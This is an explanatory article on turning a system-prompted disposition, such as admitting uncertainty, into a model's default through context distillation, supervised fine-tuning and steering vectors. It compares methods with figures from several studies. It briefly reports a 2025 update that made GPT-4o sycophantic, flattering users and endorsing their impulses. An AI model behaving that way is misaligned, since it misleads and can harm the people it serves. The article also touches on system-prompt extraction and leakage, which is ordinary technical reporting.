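# Making a Prompted Disposition Permanent: Context Distillation, Steering Vectors and Fine-Tuning

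## What does it mean to make a prompted behaviour permanent, and why do it?

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation to tell a language model how to behave. Users normally do not see it. Anthropic's *System prompts*, which publishes some of the prompts for the company's Claude chatbots, says they are used to supply current information and to encourage certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually. When the developer removes the prompt, the model returns to its default behaviour, which is how it acts without any special prompt or intervention.

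Making a prompted behaviour permanent means changing the model, or the software that runs it, so that the behaviour becomes the default. The three main methods are context distillation, supervised fine-tuning and steering vectors. All three start from a model that already behaves as its developer wants when prompted, but they differ in what they extract from it and where they put the result.

### A model that admits uncertainty

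A system prompt can make a model say when it is unsure. This behaviour is a disposition, a tendency that shows across many tasks. For example, according to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*, the July 2024 Claude prompts let the larger models warn users about possible hallucination (invented facts) on very obscure topics.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested 16 models and found that without an instruction to express uncertainty, they often gave no sign of it, even when very unsure. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, measured the effect of such an instruction on one small open model, OLMo2 13B. They asked it trivia questions in three conditions. To estimate its confidence in an answer, they sampled more answers to the same question and counted how many did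 not contradict it. A second model rated how sure the wording sounded. The score is one minus the gap between this rating and the estimated confidence, averaged over levels of confidence. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0.5 means that the wording carries no information about the confidence.

| Condition | Answer to "Who was the director of 'Two of Us'?" | Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
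| No uncertainty instruction | Bruce Beresford, stated flatly | 0.52 | 23.6% |
| With the instruction | John Henderson, "but I cannot confirm this with absolute certainty" | 0.58 | 24.9% |
| After fine-tuning, no instruction | "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director" | 0.78 | 21.9% |

The model gave three different names, a fair sign that it had not learned the right one. With the instruction, it hedged, but its hedges matched its confidence only loosely. After fine-tuning, it hedged by default.

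For the last row, Eikema and colleagues trained the model on its ordinary answers, after adding to each a hedge that matched the measured confidence. They did not train it to copy its prompted answers, so the row shows what an uncertainty default looks like but gives little evidence of how well any method copies a prompt. Prompting can also score higher than 0.58. With more elaborate system prompts, Liu and colleagues raised GPT-4o-mini from 0.57 to 0.75 on questions from the same dataset.

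### What there is to change

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training that then stay fixed from one conversation to the next. A system prompt is part of the text, so it changes the probabilities without changing the weights. The uncertainty prompt, for example, makes "possibly" a more likely next token.

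Write p(y | c, x; θ) for the probability of an answer y given a system prompt c, a user's message x and weights θ. To move the prompt into the weights is to find new weights θ′ such that

p(y | x; θ′) ≈ p(y | c, x; θ)

for whatever x a user might send. The prompt has gone from the left-hand side. The hard part is "whatever x", since training can only ever cover a sample.

Fine-tuning is the usual way to look for θ′. It adjusts the existing weights by training the model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, trains far fewer numbers because it keeps each original weight matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

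A developer can alter a model's activations as well as its weights. Activations are the vectors of numbers that each layer computes, one for every token, as the model processes text. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, they pass along a residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads from and adds to. Anything added to the stream at one layer is therefore available to all later layers.

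### Three routes

In context distillation, a student model trains without the prompt to match the output probabilities of a prompted teacher. Askell, Bai and colleagues introduced the term in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Training reduces the KL divergence between the two models' outputs, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Because the student trains on whole distributions, it can learn that "possibly" was the teacher's most likely next token and that "probably" was a close second. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) notes that the student and teacher are usually copies of the same model, and names standing safety and alignment prompts as prime candidates for context distillation.

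Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on prompted answers uses less information, because the student is trained only on the tokens the teacher produced. The developer runs the model with the prompt over many questions, then trains the model to predict the resulting answers from the questions alone. Since this requires only text, it works even when the developer can't access the teacher's probabilities.

Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged. While the model runs, the software adds a fixed vector v to the residual stream, turning an activation h into h + αv. The vector can come from comparing activations with and without the prompt, and the steering coefficient α sets its strength. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, towards obeying its system prompt when a user contradicted it. In tests on four kinds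 of conflict, obedience rose from 13% to 53% at a coefficient of 7, but by 10 the model had begun to repeat itself badly. The behaviour lasts only as long as the software keeps adding the vector.

### Reasons to drop the prompt

The oldest reason is to save space in the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. Askell and colleagues had a 4,600-word prompt and models with a window of 8,192 tokens. At roughly four tokens to three words, the prompt filled three quarters of the window. Windows have since grown, and the smallest among the seven models tested in *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) held 131,000 tokens.

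A prompt also costs computation, because each new token has to attend to the prompt as well as to everything else. Zhengxuan Wu's blog post *On representation steering* (2025) puts numbers on the extra work for a typical model of 7 billion parameters:

| Length of prompt | In a 512-token context | In a 4,096-token context | In a 16,384-token context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.20% | 0.03% | 0.008% |
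| 100 tokens | 0.39% | 0.06% | 0.016% |
| 400 tokens | 1.56% | 0.24% | 0.06% |

These figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, since Wu's own formula gives about 0.014% for the 50-token prompt in all three contexts. The prompt's share of memory is larger. The model stores data for every token in its context, so a 100-token prompt takes up about 2.5% of that store in a 4,096-token conversation, compared with roughly 0.02% for a steering vector and 0.39% for a rank-8 LoRA. Even so, the compute and memory saved by removing a short paragraph about uncertainty don't justify retraining a model. The case is stronger for very long prompts, because the overhead grows in proportion to length, but they can also be shortened without changing the model's weights. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) describes a single learned token that stands in for a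 long prompt.

A better reason, at least for developers who want to keep their instructions secret, is that prompts can leak. Outsiders extracted the versions of ChatGPT's unpublished system prompt from before and after OpenAI changed it in April 2025, and the software developer Simon Willison posted the differences (Willison, 2025, *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*). Sometimes a model reveals its instructions when asked. Claude Fable 5.1 described to Willison its rules for ending abusive conversations, which do not appear in the prompt that Anthropic publishes (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*). If a behaviour is trained into the model, its instructions can be left out of the context and cannot leak from there, though the model might still describe its own habits.

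Users can also contradict the prompt. Balp-Straffon and colleagues wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions about format and style, such as JSON against plain prose, and put one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. All eight of their models followed more than 94% of the instructions when nothing opposed them. When the instructions conflicted, the models followed the system prompt in between 10% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 96% of trials. Current models often do better than the bottom of that range. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) found that 32 model configurations followed the system prompt in 84.6% of direct conflicts on average. It is less clear that training solves this problem, because instructions can change a trained default too. For example, a user can tell a model trained to express uncertainty by default to stop hedging.

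The most interesting reason is that prompted behaviour fades. Luz de Araujo and colleagues assigned seven models fictional characters, such as HAL 9000, and ran conversations of more than 100 rounds. The characters weakened well before the context window was full, and they weakened faster when the user brought practical tasks than when the conversation was about the character. The models' scores on a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no prompt. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites experiments by Li and colleagues in which models drifted from their instructions sooner, within eight rounds. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports broken format rules and lengthening output in long coding sessions across 23 frontier models.

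If prompted behaviour decays towards the default, changing the default should help, because the model would then drift towards the behaviour. This is an inference, and two findings limit it. *Drift No More?* (2025) finds that drift levels off and that simple reminders reduce it, so a developer may be able to keep the prompt and repeat it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) finds that trained defaults also drift. It tracked the activations of three open models, which shifted away from the usual assistant character in long conversations about philosophy and therapy but stayed mostly stable in coding conversations.

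### Reasons to keep it

Anyone who has the text of a prompt can read what the developer asked for, which they couldn't do by looking at a few million altered weights. A prompt is also quick to change. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the harm, then began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took around 24 hours. Users would have waited longer if retraining had been the only remedy.

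In practice, developers sometimes remove an instruction from the prompt and later restore it. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 included an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The prompt for Opus 4.7 did not, presumably because the new model had lost the habit, as *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) suggests. Less than five months later, the instruction was back in the prompt for Fable 5.1, where it took up two sentences.

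### Four tests

Whether a method has worked depends on what one checks, and four checks matter here: fidelity, generalisation, side effects and prompt artifacts.

Fidelity is how closely the changed model, without the prompt, matches the original model with it. One can measure it by comparing the two models' probabilities, using KL divergence, or by comparing their behaviour. *Harness-Zero* (2026) compares behaviour for a model trained to work without its harness, which is its usual tools, memory and written guidance. The researchers picked out habits that the original model showed on a given task with the full harness and never without it, then counted how often the trained model showed them on the same tasks. On spreadsheet work, the trained model edited the existing workbook, as it should, in 31 of 34 cases and ran its final script in 52 of 75. In the running example, the equivalent test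 is whether the student hedges on the questions where the prompted teacher hedged.

Many papers report task accuracy instead of fidelity, but accuracy is a poor substitute. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) distilled a medical system prompt into Llama-3.2-3B. The model answered 59.4% of test questions correctly without the prompt and 66.4% with it. It scored 71.0% after ordinary context distillation and 76.3% after a variant that trains on the student's own text. That is a clear gain in medical accuracy, but a student that beats its teacher by 9.9 points must differ from it on at least 9.9% of the questions. Some of the gain may also come from practice at the exam. Even two models with the same accuracy can differ in tone, caution and which questions they miss. The fine-tuned OLMo model fails the test of fidelity because it did better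 than the prompted model. A faithful copy would have scored about 0.58 and reproduced the prompted model's misplaced hedges.

A behaviour generalises if it appears on inputs unlike those in training. Eikema and colleagues trained on one trivia dataset and found nearly the same score on two others, 0.76 and 0.77. That is encouraging but narrow, because all three consist of short factual questions. A disposition should also hold across larger changes of subject. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) tests this by training on general knowledge, school mathematics and trivia, then testing on medicine and law.

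Side effects are changes that nobody asked for, such as lost knowledge, and their measured size depends on the baseline. On Natural Questions, one of the two further trivia sets, the fine-tuned OLMo model answered 41.4% of questions correctly. That was 3.3 points below the original model without the uncertainty instruction and 6.6 points below the original with it. The larger loss is the relevant one for a developer who wants to replace the prompt with fine-tuning.

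Prompt artifacts are unwanted traces of the prompt in the changed model. For example, a student might tell a user that it is flagging its uncertainty "as instructed" when the conversation contains no such instruction. Fidelity scores will not reveal this problem and may even be higher because of it. If the prompted teacher sometimes mentions its instructions, a perfect copy will too.

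## How does context distillation move a prompt into the weights?

### A prompt made of conversations

Context distillation began as a way to get rid of a very long prompt. In 2021, Askell and colleagues had a family of language models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, that could continue any text but did not behave as assistants. Two of the researchers wrote fourteen fictional conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, and placed them before the user's first message. The models took on the assistant's character and extended it beyond the examples, often avoiding harmful behaviour even though no conversation in the prompt showed a refusal.

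Fine-tuning a model on the text of such a prompt has a different effect from putting the prompt in its context. Askell and colleagues illustrated the difference with counting. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its context gives a very high probability to 64 as the next token, but a model fine-tuned on the same list does not do so when its context is empty. It has learned that such lists are common, so it will continue one that has already been started. Similarly, fine-tuning on the sentence "Say when you are unsure" should make a model more likely to write that sentence, which doesn't help a developer who wants it to hedge.

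They therefore trained the model on the prompt's effect on its predictions. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, was

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is text from a large corpus, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. The loss reaches zero when p_θ without the prompt makes the same predictions as p₀ with it.

The researchers ran the 52-billion-parameter model on text samples with the prompt in front. Half were ordinary pretraining text, and half were questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange, formatted as conversations. At each position, they stored the probabilities of the 50 likeliest next tokens and pooled the rest into a 51st category. They then trained models of every size to match these probabilities. Learning from a much larger model may have helped the smaller ones, since the prompt tended to confuse small models.

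On about 200 test comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the distilled models did about as well as prompted ones. They did better than models fine-tuned on the prompt's text, though that advantage shrank when two short example conversations preceded each test. Distillation and prompting also reduced toxic language by similar amounts. Contractors who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost something. All these results are averages over many answers, so they are weak evidence that distillation faithfully reproduces the prompted model's behavior.

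### Instructions, examples and reasoning steps

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, treated the technique as a general way for a model to learn. They distilled three kinds of context, each with a different model:

| What the teacher had | Measure | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions with four examples | Overlap with reference answers, out of 100 | 9.0 | 34.7 | 43.4 |
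| Four examples of database queries | Exact matches | 0.3% | 22.1% | 27.7% |
| Eight examples of database queries | Exact matches | 0.3% | 27.9% | 28.2% |
| Written-out steps for adding numbers of up to eight digits | Correct sums | 0% | 95% | 93% |

In the instruction test, the student saw only the bare input, so it had no way to know what to do with it. Distillation closed about three quarters of the performance gap between student and teacher. In the addition test, the researchers deleted the teacher's working and trained the student on the final answers alone, so it learned to give the sum directly. Distilling the database examples also worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on them, which reached 13.4% with four examples and 18.9% with eight.

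A smaller experiment by Snell and colleagues came closer to distilling a disposition. They instructed the teacher to complete negative film reviews so that they ended on a positive note, and instructed the student only to complete them. GPT-3 rated how positive the results were on a scale from 0 to 1. Distillation raised the student's score from 0.24 to 0.96, about the same as the teacher's. When they distilled a neutral instruction instead, the score reached only 0.34, so most of the change came from the content of the prompt. They tested this only on film reviews.

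### The procedure

The same steps apply to a short system prompt, such as one asking a model to admit uncertainty:

1. Choose a set of queries. They need no correct answers, because the teacher's behaviour is the target.
2. Run the teacher with the prompt and let it answer each query.
3. At every position in the answer, record the teacher's probabilities for the next token.
4. Run the student over the same query and answer, without the prompt, and record its probabilities too.
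5. Compute the KL divergence at each position, average the results, and adjust the student's weights slightly to reduce the average. Then repeat with more queries.

In the notation of the previous section, with θ₀ for the teacher's fixed weights and y₍<t₎ for the first t − 1 tokens of the answer, the loss for one answer of T tokens is

(1/T) Σₜ KL( p(· | c, x, y₍<t₎; θ₀) ‖ p(· | x, y₍<t₎; θ) )

When teacher and student start as copies of one model, they differ only in that the teacher has the prompt. If the prompt doesn't change the teacher's output distribution on a query, the loss on that query starts at zero. The query is still worth including because the loss will penalise the student for drifting on it later in training.

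The choice of queries limits what the student can learn. Snell and colleagues showed this by training a student to link four tasks to four numbers, then shuffling the numbers and training again. In one version, each number appeared only with its own kind of input, so the student learned to recognise the input and largely ignored the number. It scored 68% with the right number, but with a wrong number it still did the input's usual task with 61% accuracy. When the researchers mixed the inputs, the student scored 70% with the right number, and its accuracy on the input's usual task with a wrong number fell to 16%. The two students would have scored almost the same on a test that used only matching numbers and inputs.

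The uncertainty prompt can lead to the same mistake. If every training question is obscure trivia, the teacher hedges almost every time. A student that hedges on all trivia then has nearly the same loss as one that hedges only when it is unsure, so training doesn't favour the better rule. The developer needs to include easy trivia and hard questions on other subjects to separate the two. Behaviours that the prompt rarely brings out are even harder to teach, because they contribute so little to the loss that training can miss them.

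*Doc-to-LoRA* suggests how much coverage matters. The paper distilled short passages into a 2-billion-parameter model, asked it questions about them, and scored its answers relative to those the same model gave with the passage in its prompt. Ordinary context distillation scored 51% with 20 generated training questions per passage and 65% with 100. Training on the test question itself scored 99%, so the weights could hold the information, and most of the shortfall came from training on the wrong questions. A disposition is even harder to cover than a passage, which has only a finite number of facts to ask about.

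### Two directions for the same comparison

KL divergence is a weighted average, and its value depends on which model's probabilities are used as the weights. Suppose a user asks who directed an obscure film, and the answer can begin in only two ways. The prompted teacher gives "I'm not sure" a probability of 0.7 and a direct answer 0.3. The student, without the prompt, gives "I'm not sure" 0.1 and a direct answer 0.9.

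Forward KL weights each error by the teacher's probability:

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) = 1.36 − 0.33 = 1.03

Reverse KL weights it by the student's:

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) = −0.19 + 0.99 = 0.79

The units are nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. The forward figure is large because the student rarely hedges where the teacher usually does. The reverse figure is large because the student often answers directly where the teacher seldom does. With only two options these are the same mistake, so the two figures are not far apart. They separate when the mistake is extreme, or when there is a third option, such as refusing to answer:

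| Student's error | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges with probability 0.1 instead of 0.7 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| Hedges with probability 0.001 instead of 0.7 | 4.22 | 1.20 |
| Refuses with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Refuses with probability 0.1 instead of 0.000001 | 0.11 | 1.06 |

(In the last two rows, the student otherwise keeps the teacher's balance between hedging and answering.)

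When the student leaves out something the teacher does, forward KL grows without limit as the student's probability of doing it approaches zero, while reverse KL levels off at 1.20. *E²-OPSD* (2026) describes in general terms how this pattern reverses for behaviour the student has added. Forward KL stays small for the unwanted refusals, however unlikely the teacher is to refuse, while reverse KL grows without limit as the teacher's probability of refusing approaches zero.

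The strength of the correction follows the same pattern. A model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. When the student hedges with probability 0.1, forward KL pushes up the hedge's score about twice as hard as reverse KL does. At a probability of 0.001, forward KL pushes about 90 times as hard. This is a reason to prefer forward KL when the default model almost never shows the prompted behaviour.

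Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters only when the match is imperfect, as it usually is. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with a teacher whose distribution has two separate peaks and a student that can form only one bell curve. Minimizing forward KL spreads the curve over both peaks and puts much of its probability in the gap between them, where the teacher has little. Minimizing reverse KL fits the curve to one peak and misses the other. Researchers call the first behavior mode-covering and the second mode-seeking.

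### Training on the student's own text

Another choice is whose text the student trains on. The procedure above uses the teacher's, but once deployed, the student has to continue its own. Suppose it begins an answer with "The director was". The prompted teacher would seldom have begun so flatly, so the training answers contain few examples of how to recover. Song and Zheng connect this problem with older work on imitation learning. A learner that makes errors at a small rate ε in situations the teacher encounters can, in the worst case, accumulate extra loss proportional to εT² over T steps, because each error leads to unfamiliar situations where further errors are likely.

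In February 2026, Ye and colleagues proposed on-policy context distillation, which trains the student on its own answers. The student first answers a batch of queries without the prompt. The teacher is given the prompt, the query and the student's answer, and computes its own next-word probabilities at each position in the answer. Training lowers the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's probabilities, averaged over the answer. In the film example, a teacher with the uncertainty prompt might favour "possibly" after "The director was", so the student would learn to hedge even after a confident start.

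A full comparison covers every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000. Ye and colleagues included only the 256 with the highest probability under the student. This is a reasonable shortcut because reverse KL gives little weight to the other tokens, but training then ignores any token that is likely under the teacher and outside the student's top 256. Askell and colleagues selected tokens by the teacher's ranking instead, which keeps these tokens in the comparison.

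The teacher can stay frozen or change along with the student. A moving teacher uses the same weights as the student but is given the prompt, so every update also changes the outputs the student is trained to match. Ye and colleagues found that this could make training diverge. On a medical prompt, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 56.8% accuracy with a frozen teacher and 50.0% with a moving one. On a puzzle game, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 53.9% with a frozen teacher and 18.8% with a moving one. Freezing is the natural choice anyway for a developer who wants to preserve a prompt's effect, since the goal is to match the original prompted model.

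The teacher can also be larger than the student. Ye and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write notes on solving mathematics problems. Putting the notes in a smaller model's prompt could lower its accuracy, but the smaller model became more accurate when it was trained to match the larger model, which had the notes in its prompt. Distillation can therefore give a small model the benefit of a prompt that it cannot use directly. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) extends the method to image generators.

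### Results with system prompts

Ye and colleagues tested two system prompts. The medical prompt asked for careful, evidence-based answers to multiple-choice questions. The safety prompt was for judging whether a text was offensive or hateful. In each case, teacher and student were the same size and the teacher was frozen. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Prompt and model | No prompt | With prompt | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
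|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

The on-policy method did better in five of the six rows, by 1.1 to 5.3 points. The off-policy version used both the teacher's text and forward KL, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed to the gap. Song and Zheng treat the source of the text and the direction of the KL as separate choices, and a fair test would change one at a time.

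The score of 30.7% is oddly low, because guessing on yes-or-no questions should get about half of them right. The model probably gave many answers that were not in the required format, and distillation probably taught it, in part, how to present an answer.

### Why does the student beat its teacher?

In all six rows, both kinds of student score higher than the prompted model they copied. This is surprising, because the training contains no correct answers. Snell and colleagues regarded the teacher's score as a ceiling in most settings, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 406* says a student can't outperform its teacher.

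Part of the explanation is how Ye and colleagues chose the scores. They tested versions of the model saved every two steps over 50 steps of training, then averaged the three highest test accuracies. With 500 test questions, chance alone moves a score by about two points in either direction, so picking the best three of 25 versions inflates the student's score relative to the teacher's, which wasn't selected this way.

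Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, repeated the tests with code built on the original. They trained for 100 steps and averaged the last three saved versions instead of the best three. In seven of their eight combinations of model and task, the student scored below its prompted teacher. The two Llama models had the same prompts in both studies, so their on-policy results can be set side by side:

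| Prompt and model | Teacher, Ye and colleagues | Student, Ye and colleagues | Teacher, Wang and colleagues | Student, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 77.1 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 66.4 | 76.3 | 73.2 | 74.8 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.3 | 79.6 | 77.5 | 75.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 69.5 | 83.1 | 74.1 | 73.8 |

On the medical questions, the students did about equally well in both studies, but the teachers scored about seven points higher in the repeat. The models and prompts were the same, so the difference must come from the testing. Wang and colleagues always took the most likely next token. The other group may have generated answers with some randomness, which my guess is would have lowered the untrained teacher's score more than the student's, if training had made the student's choices more decisive. On the safety questions,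 the students' scores also fell, by 4.3 and 9.3 points, which is consistent with the selection of the best versions.

The repeat used a single training run for each combination, so its small differences mean little. But it casts doubt on the idea that distillation reliably improves on the prompt. The student ended up within two or three points of its teacher, as one would expect from a method that copies. Wang and colleagues also found that putting the prompt back often made the student worse.

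A student can still legitimately outperform its teacher. Practice may help, since both studies trained on questions from the same datasets as the test questions. If the teacher makes random slips, such as losing the answer format on one question in ten, a student trained on many of its answers can learn the usual pattern and drop the slips. It can't drop consistent mistakes this way, because it can't tell them from the behaviour it should copy. In the Thinking Machines Lab tutorial, which trains on the teacher's answers alone, a prompted model labelled the language of twelve sentences and mistook Turkish for English and Urdu for Arabic. The student made the same two mistakes on new sentences.

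Distillation also copies faults caused by the prompt. Snell and colleagues distilled prompts that each changed one fact. Their model answered 80% of questions about neighbouring facts correctly without the prompt, but only 58% with it, because the prompt also affected those answers. After distillation, the student scored 48%.

The larger problem for installing a disposition is that these are task prompts. The medical prompt also asks for clear, concise answers with reasons, and the safety prompt asks for a balanced perspective. Those are dispositions, but nobody checked whether the students became clearer or more balanced in other conversations. Even for accuracy, the evidence outside the training subject is mixed. Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt on-policy into a small Qwen model, which kept its medical accuracy and scored about four points higher on it than the off-policy version.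 Wang and colleagues distilled the medical prompt into Llama-3.1-8B, also on-policy, and the model's safety accuracy dropped substantially.

### Weights in a single pass

All these methods need a new round of training for each prompt. *Doc-to-LoRA* does the training once, in advance, by building a second network that reads a text and outputs the weight change. The text first passes through the unmodified language model. From the activations at each layer, the second network produces the two thin matrices of a LoRA for the next layer. If H(c) is the weight change that it produces for a text c, its training minimises

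KL( p(y | x, c; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ + H(c)) )

averaged over about 3.2 million texts and questions about them. This is ordinary context distillation with forward KL, except that the updates go to the network that writes the LoRA, and the language model's own weights θ never change.

Once trained, the network produced a LoRA in less than a tenth of a second on the test with short passages. With that LoRA, the model reached 87% of the score of a model that could read the passage. Ordinary distillation with 100 questions took over ten minutes per passage and reached 65%, though the researchers expect it would outperform their network with hundreds or thousands of questions.

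They trained the network on documents, so it may not work well for behavioural prompts. In one experiment, they replaced the passage with the sentence "You are a useful assistant", the nearest thing to a system prompt in their tests, and asked the same factual questions. The model scored 0.20 with this sentence in its context, 0.21 after ordinary distillation, and 0.10 with the LoRA from the fast network. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat every question as being about the text it was given, since that was always true in training.

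## How does fine-tuning on prompted answers differ from distillation?

Supervised fine-tuning on prompted answers copies the teacher's text and ignores the probabilities behind it. The recipe has four steps:

1. Give the model the system prompt and have it answer a large set of questions.
2. Throw out bad answers, such as those that mention the prompt.
3. Delete the prompt from the remaining examples.
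4. Train the model to predict each answer from its question alone.

Some researchers also call fine-tuning on prompted answers context distillation. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses the name for an experiment on a model that grades answers. The researchers put an expert grader's feedback in the model's prompt, had it write its own gradings, removed any that mentioned the feedback, and fine-tuned on the rest. This recovered about 80% of the performance gap, as much as training on the same amount of the expert's own writing did. The shared name makes sense because the two methods have nearly the same mathematical target.

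### The same target with a noisier signal

The loss in SFT is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the training tokens, where p is the student's probability for each token. If the tokens are samples from a teacher with distribution q, then

H(q, p) = −Σ q ln p = −Σ q ln q + Σ q ln(q/p) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q) is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its output is. Training the student can't change H(q), so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the forward KL. Lambert derives the result this way in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, and *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) states it for whole answers.

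In the film example, where the prompted teacher hedges with probability 0.7 and the student with probability 0.1, the average SFT loss is

0.7 × ln(1/0.1) + 0.3 × ln(1/0.9) = 1.64

The teacher's entropy is 0.61, and 1.64 − 0.61 = 1.03, which is the forward KL calculated earlier.

SFT and distillation give the same average push, but single SFT examples can push in opposite directions. Suppose the teacher hedges with probability 0.7 and the student with probability 0.1. A hedge in the training data pushes the student's raw score for hedging up by 0.9 (one minus its current probability), and a direct answer pushes it down by 0.1, so the average push is 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.6. Distillation gives a push of 0.6 every time, because it compares the two probabilities directly. This matters most when the student has already learned the behaviour. Once the student's probability reaches 0.7, distillation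 stops pushing, while SFT still pushes up by 0.3 or down by 0.7 depending on the example, with an average of zero.

Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues argue in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) that a student needs many examples to average out these disturbances, and that until then the disturbances can overwrite the student's existing knowledge.

### When the targets come apart

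The derivation assumes that the training answers are fair samples from the teacher, but in practice they often aren't. Developers tend to sample at a low temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier, because it gives cleaner text. At a temperature of 0.25, the teacher in the film example would hedge 97% of the time instead of 70%. A student trained on those answers would learn to hedge almost always, which is a serious distortion for a disposition such as calibrated uncertainty.

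Repetition has a similar effect. With one answer per question and many passes over the data, the student can lower its loss by memorising the answers. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to call software tools. At points in the training answers where other words would also have been reasonable, the model before SFT gave the training answer's token an average probability of 0.10, or 0.55 if it could see the answer in its prompt. After SFT, the probability was 0.94. The answers came from a dataset rather than from the model itself, which probably made the effect larger.

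Filtering deliberately changes the distribution the student is trained to match. If an answer y passes the filter with probability a(y), the student's target becomes proportional to p(y | c, x) × a(y). In the film example, a filter that drops half of the direct answers would raise the hedging rate from 70% to 0.7/0.85, or 82%. The student then copies its teacher less faithfully but may be a better model. Filtering is also a simple way to reduce phrases copied from the teacher's context. It should help distillation less, because a distilled student learns the probability that the teacher gave to a phrase such as "as instructed" at each position, even in answers where the teacher wrote something else.

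### A test with facts

Kujanpää and colleagues compared the two methods on knowledge instead of behaviour. Their teacher had a passage of text in its prompt, and the student had to answer questions about it without the passage. In the main comparison, the model wrote its own training questions and answers, and both methods used the same questions and the same size of LoRA. These are the percentages of correct answers for Llama-3-8B on four kinds of text:

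| Method | Temperature of training answers | Amazon reviews | Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 1.5 | 86.1 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 79.5 |
| Distillation | 0.25 | 83.6 | 93.9 | 92.7 | 79.0 |
| SFT | 0.25 | 75.9 | 89.5 | 87.5 | 69.8 |
| SFT | 1.5 | 75.0 | 88.8 | 85.1 | 64.1 |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison, since their answers were sampled at the same temperature, and there distillation leads by 4.4 to 9.2 points. Varied answers helped distillation and hurt SFT, as one would expect, because SFT trains the model to produce any odd word in a sampled answer. Distillation uses that word only as context and trains the model to match the teacher's probabilities for what follows.

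SFT needed roughly ten times as many questions to match distillation with 20 questions per test item, and it never reached distillation's best score. More data would have closed the gap if noise were the only cause. Memorisation may explain the rest, because the 8-billion-parameter model made about ten passes over its data. These figures are also hard to apply to dispositions, because a date is either right or wrong, while there are many good ways to express doubt, and the experiment didn't measure tone.

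Answers from a larger model didn't help the 8-billion-parameter student much. When Llama-3-70B wrote the SFT answers, accuracy changed by less than two points on every set and fell on three of the four. Answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered the Reddit score from 69.8% to 60.5%. The researchers suspect that the student spent its training learning the other model's style. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, which wrote poor training data itself, did gain from a larger model's answers on all four sets.

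### Answers written by someone else

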